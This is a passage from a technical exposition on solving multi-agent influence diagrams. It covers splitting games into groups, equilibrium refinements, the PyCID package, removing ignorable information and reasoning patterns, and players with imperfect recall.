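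The game for one pair needs to branch only on the two decisions and on what the two owners can see. Its tree has at most six three-way branchings in a row, and so at most 729 ends, however long the road is. Koller and Milch solved each pair's game with Gambit and found that the total time grew polynomially with the number of owners. They solved a road with 34 owners in 1 hour and 21 minutes, although the full game tree would have about 3 × 10³² ends.

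The payoffs in each small game are averages over everything outside it, and these can be hard to compute. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) note in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that calculating probabilities in a Bayesian network is, in the worst case, about as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. The calculation takes polynomial time if the network's treewidth is small, as it is for the road.

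A simple diagram can also be exponentially larger than the game tree. This can happen when the available decisions depend heavily on what happened earlier, because the diagram then needs entries for many combinations that can't occur. Listing probabilities and rules as small trees instead of tables avoids this.

### Choosing among a group's equilibria

A group may have several equilibria, and which one we choose affects every group that relies on it. To find more than one equilibrium of the whole game, we have to solve the remaining groups again for each choice. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) does this for equilibria without randomisation. Whenever two actions tie, the program copies the partial solution for each action and continues with both copies.

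Even complete branching misses some Nash equilibria. In one of Hammond and colleagues' examples, two taxis choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one next door. Tips are better at the expensive hotel, but the taxis lose business if they stop in the same place. The second taxi sees where the first stopped, so its decision doesn't rely on the first taxi's rule, and the algorithm solves that decision first. The second taxi's best rule is to choose whichever hotel the first didn't. The first taxi then takes the expensive one.

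The game has two other equilibria without randomisation. In one, the second taxi always stops at the expensive hotel, so the first takes the cheap one. Like the planned price war in the previous section, this is a threat the second taxi would not want to carry out. In the other, the second taxi always chooses the cheap hotel, even if the first is already there. The algorithm finds neither, because it chooses the second taxi's best response to each choice the first taxi could make.

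This is the same selection that backward induction makes in a game tree, but it can be stricter in a diagram. Hammond and colleagues define a subgame of a diagram as a part that includes everything relevant to its decisions and every node on a directed path between two of its nodes. Every subgame of the game tree has a counterpart in the diagram, but the diagram can have more. One of their examples has four smaller subgames in the diagram and none in the tree.

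In the tree-poisoning game, Alice poisons the tree in equilibrium, so she loses nothing by also planning never to build if she hasn't poisoned it. This plan is part of a Nash equilibrium, and even of a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game tree, because the game tree has no smaller subgames. But in the diagram, Doctor and Patio belong to a subgame that starts after Alice has decided not to poison. There she would gain by building when a doctor comes, so the plan is not part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the diagram.

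Within a group there are no smaller subgames to rule out bad plans. Hammond and colleagues therefore adapt a second test, trembling-hand perfection. An equilibrium passes if it is the limit of equilibria of games in which every player makes mistakes with some small probability, as that probability shrinks to zero. In their example, two governments decide simultaneously whether to launch a cyberattack on each other. An attacker gains little, but a government that is attacked without attacking suffers most. There is one equilibrium in which both attack and another in which neither does. If each side might attack by mistake, attacking is the better choice, so only the equilibrium in which both attack passes.

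PyCID, an open-source Python package by Hammond and colleagues, draws diagrams and relevance graphs and finds all subgame-perfect equilibria in which no player randomises. It can also convert a diagram into a game tree for Gambit. Hammond and colleagues prove that this conversion preserves Nash equilibria and trembling-hand perfect equilibria.

### When everything is in one group

Splitting saves nothing if every decision relies on every other, directly or through a chain, because all the decisions then form one group, and this is common. For example, a graphical game is a diagram in which each player makes one decision and observes nothing. If neighbours affect each other's payoffs, their decisions rely on each other, so a connected graph of players forms a single group even if it is a simple path. Blum and colleagues prove that deciding whether a diagram has a second equilibrium is NP-hard,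 even if no node has more than five arrows into it.

They also show how to use the structure inside a group. Their solver uses the sequence form and follows the continuation method's path to an equilibrium. As before, it spends most of each step calculating how expected payoffs respond to changes in another player's strategy. In a game tree, this means summing over an enormous number of ends. In a diagram, the solver can treat each payoff node separately, using only the joint probabilities of the nodes that determine the payoff and of the two players' decisions and observations.

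A standard algorithm for Bayesian networks supplies these probabilities. It arranges the nodes in overlapping clusters that form a tree, as in the definition of treewidth, and passes tables of probabilities between neighbouring clusters. With c clusters, u payoff nodes, n players and at most d entries in a cluster's table, calculating the responses takes time proportional to

c²d³ + u·n·d⁴.

The number d grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, but on a long road the clusters stay small. Each step then takes time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of players. As with graphical games, there is no proven limit on the number of steps.

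Blum and colleagues tested the solver on two families of games in which all decisions form one group, so Koller and Milch's method alone would not help. In the first, players along a chain have three actions each and random payoffs. In the second, landowners plan and then build either a shop or a house, and are penalized if they don't build what they planned. Before building, each receives an unreliable report of what a neighbour has planned. Each prefers to differ from the neighbour before them and to be copied by the one after.

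The solver handled chain games with up to 21 players and road games with up to 9 owners. The game tree for 9 owners would have 2²⁶ (about 67 million) endings. Both Gambit and the same continuation method applied to the game tree needed too much time and memory for the larger games. Only two of the chain games required a restart, but road games with 8 owners needed 1.2 restarts on average. Because the solver required every sequence of a player's moves to have a weight of at least 1/10,000, it found extremely accurate equilibria of slightly altered games rather than the original ones.

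### Removing what doesn't matter

Perfect recall makes diagrams larger, because every decision needs arrows from all the player's earlier decisions and observations. Jiang points out that the rule for a player's last decision is as large as the whole sequence form. After 19 two-way decisions, the rule for the twentieth must cover at least 2¹⁹ = 524,288 cases.

A player can often ignore much of what they observe. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) studies when we can delete arrows into decisions so that every equilibrium of the smaller diagram is also an equilibrium of the original. The basic test is whether an observation can still influence the player's payoffs, given the decision and the player's other observations.

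The test is more complicated when several players see the same thing. Suppose each landowner in Koller and Milch's game could also see the plots two places to the north. These plots don't affect the owner's payoff, but if the owner across the road takes them into account, they become a clue to what that owner will do. The procedure therefore starts by assuming that nobody uses any observation, then restores only the arrows that matter given those already restored. It never restores the arrows from the distant plots. This can remove equilibria in which both owners use a distant plot as a signal to coordinate, but the equilibria that remain are valid, because if one owner ignores the signal, the other has no reason to use it.

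We can sometimes remove whole decisions too. Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal showed in 2007 that a player can have only four kinds of reason to care about a decision, which they call reasoning patterns:

- Direct effect: the decision affects the player's own payoff without passing through anyone else's decision, as building the patio does.
- Manipulation: the decision changes what is best for another player. By taking the expensive hotel, the first taxi makes it less attractive to the second.
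- Signalling: the decision tells another player something about what the first player knows, as a bet in poker does.
- Revealing or denying: the decision controls how much another player finds out, as when a seller decides whether to allow an inspection.

Each pattern corresponds to certain paths in the diagram, so a computer can look for the patterns without knowing the payoffs. *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2008) uses this to simplify diagrams. Its algorithm replaces every decision that has no reasoning pattern with a uniformly random choice, deletes the arrows into it, and removes ignorable observations. It repeats these steps until nothing changes, since one removal can make others possible. For example, if a player gathers information only to send a message, and the message turns out to be useless, gathering the information is pointless too.

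The algorithm takes polynomial time, and the order of removal doesn't affect the result. Any equilibrium of the simplified game, together with random choices at the removed decisions, is an equilibrium of the original. Pfeffer and Gal's theorem assumes that players don't let irrelevant information affect their choices. Every game has an equilibrium in which they don't, but the simplified game may leave out others.

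### Players who forget

Perfect recall is often unrealistic, and Fox and colleagues distinguish two ways it can fail. A forgetful player doesn't remember what they saw or chose earlier. An absent-minded player doesn't even remember whether they have already made a decision.

Their example of forgetfulness is much like the game in the previous section where Alice forgets her first choice, and it has no equilibrium for the same reason. Bob plays matching pennies, but he has to submit his move in advance and confirm it from memory, and he loses if the two moves differ. Suppose he submits and confirms heads when only tails would win. He would win by changing both moves, but changing only one doesn't help because the moves would then differ. The argument that a player can't gain from several changes if no single change helps therefore fails for Bob.

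In the relevance graph, Bob's two decisions form a loop because each relies on the other. A player has sufficient recall if their own decisions form no loops. This is weaker than perfect recall, because it lets players forget things that no longer matter, but it still guarantees an equilibrium. Koller and Milch's proof uses perfect recall only to rule out such loops, so their algorithm also works with sufficient recall.

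The standard example of absent-mindedness is a driver who passes two exits and can't tell them apart. The payoff is 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for taking neither. A plan of always exiting therefore yields 0, and a plan of never exiting yields 1. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. So randomising separately at each exit is better than choosing between the two plans in advance. Fox and colleagues represent this in a diagram by connecting both decisions to one shared rule, which the driver samples from twice.

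Forgetful and absent-minded players will always have an equilibrium if each player can randomise over complete strategies before the game starts, or if correlated equilibria are allowed. Without either, it can be very hard to tell whether an equilibrium exists. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) proves that deciding this for a game tree is at least as hard as any problem in ∃ℝ, a class of problems based on statements about real numbers.

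Distinguishing games that have an equilibrium from games that lack even an approximate one is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. A proposed approximate equilibrium is short enough to write down, but checking it means ruling out every better strategy, which is itself a hard problem when players forget. An algorithm that splits a diagram into groups may therefore reach a group that has no equilibrium, and may be unable to detect this in a reasonable time.
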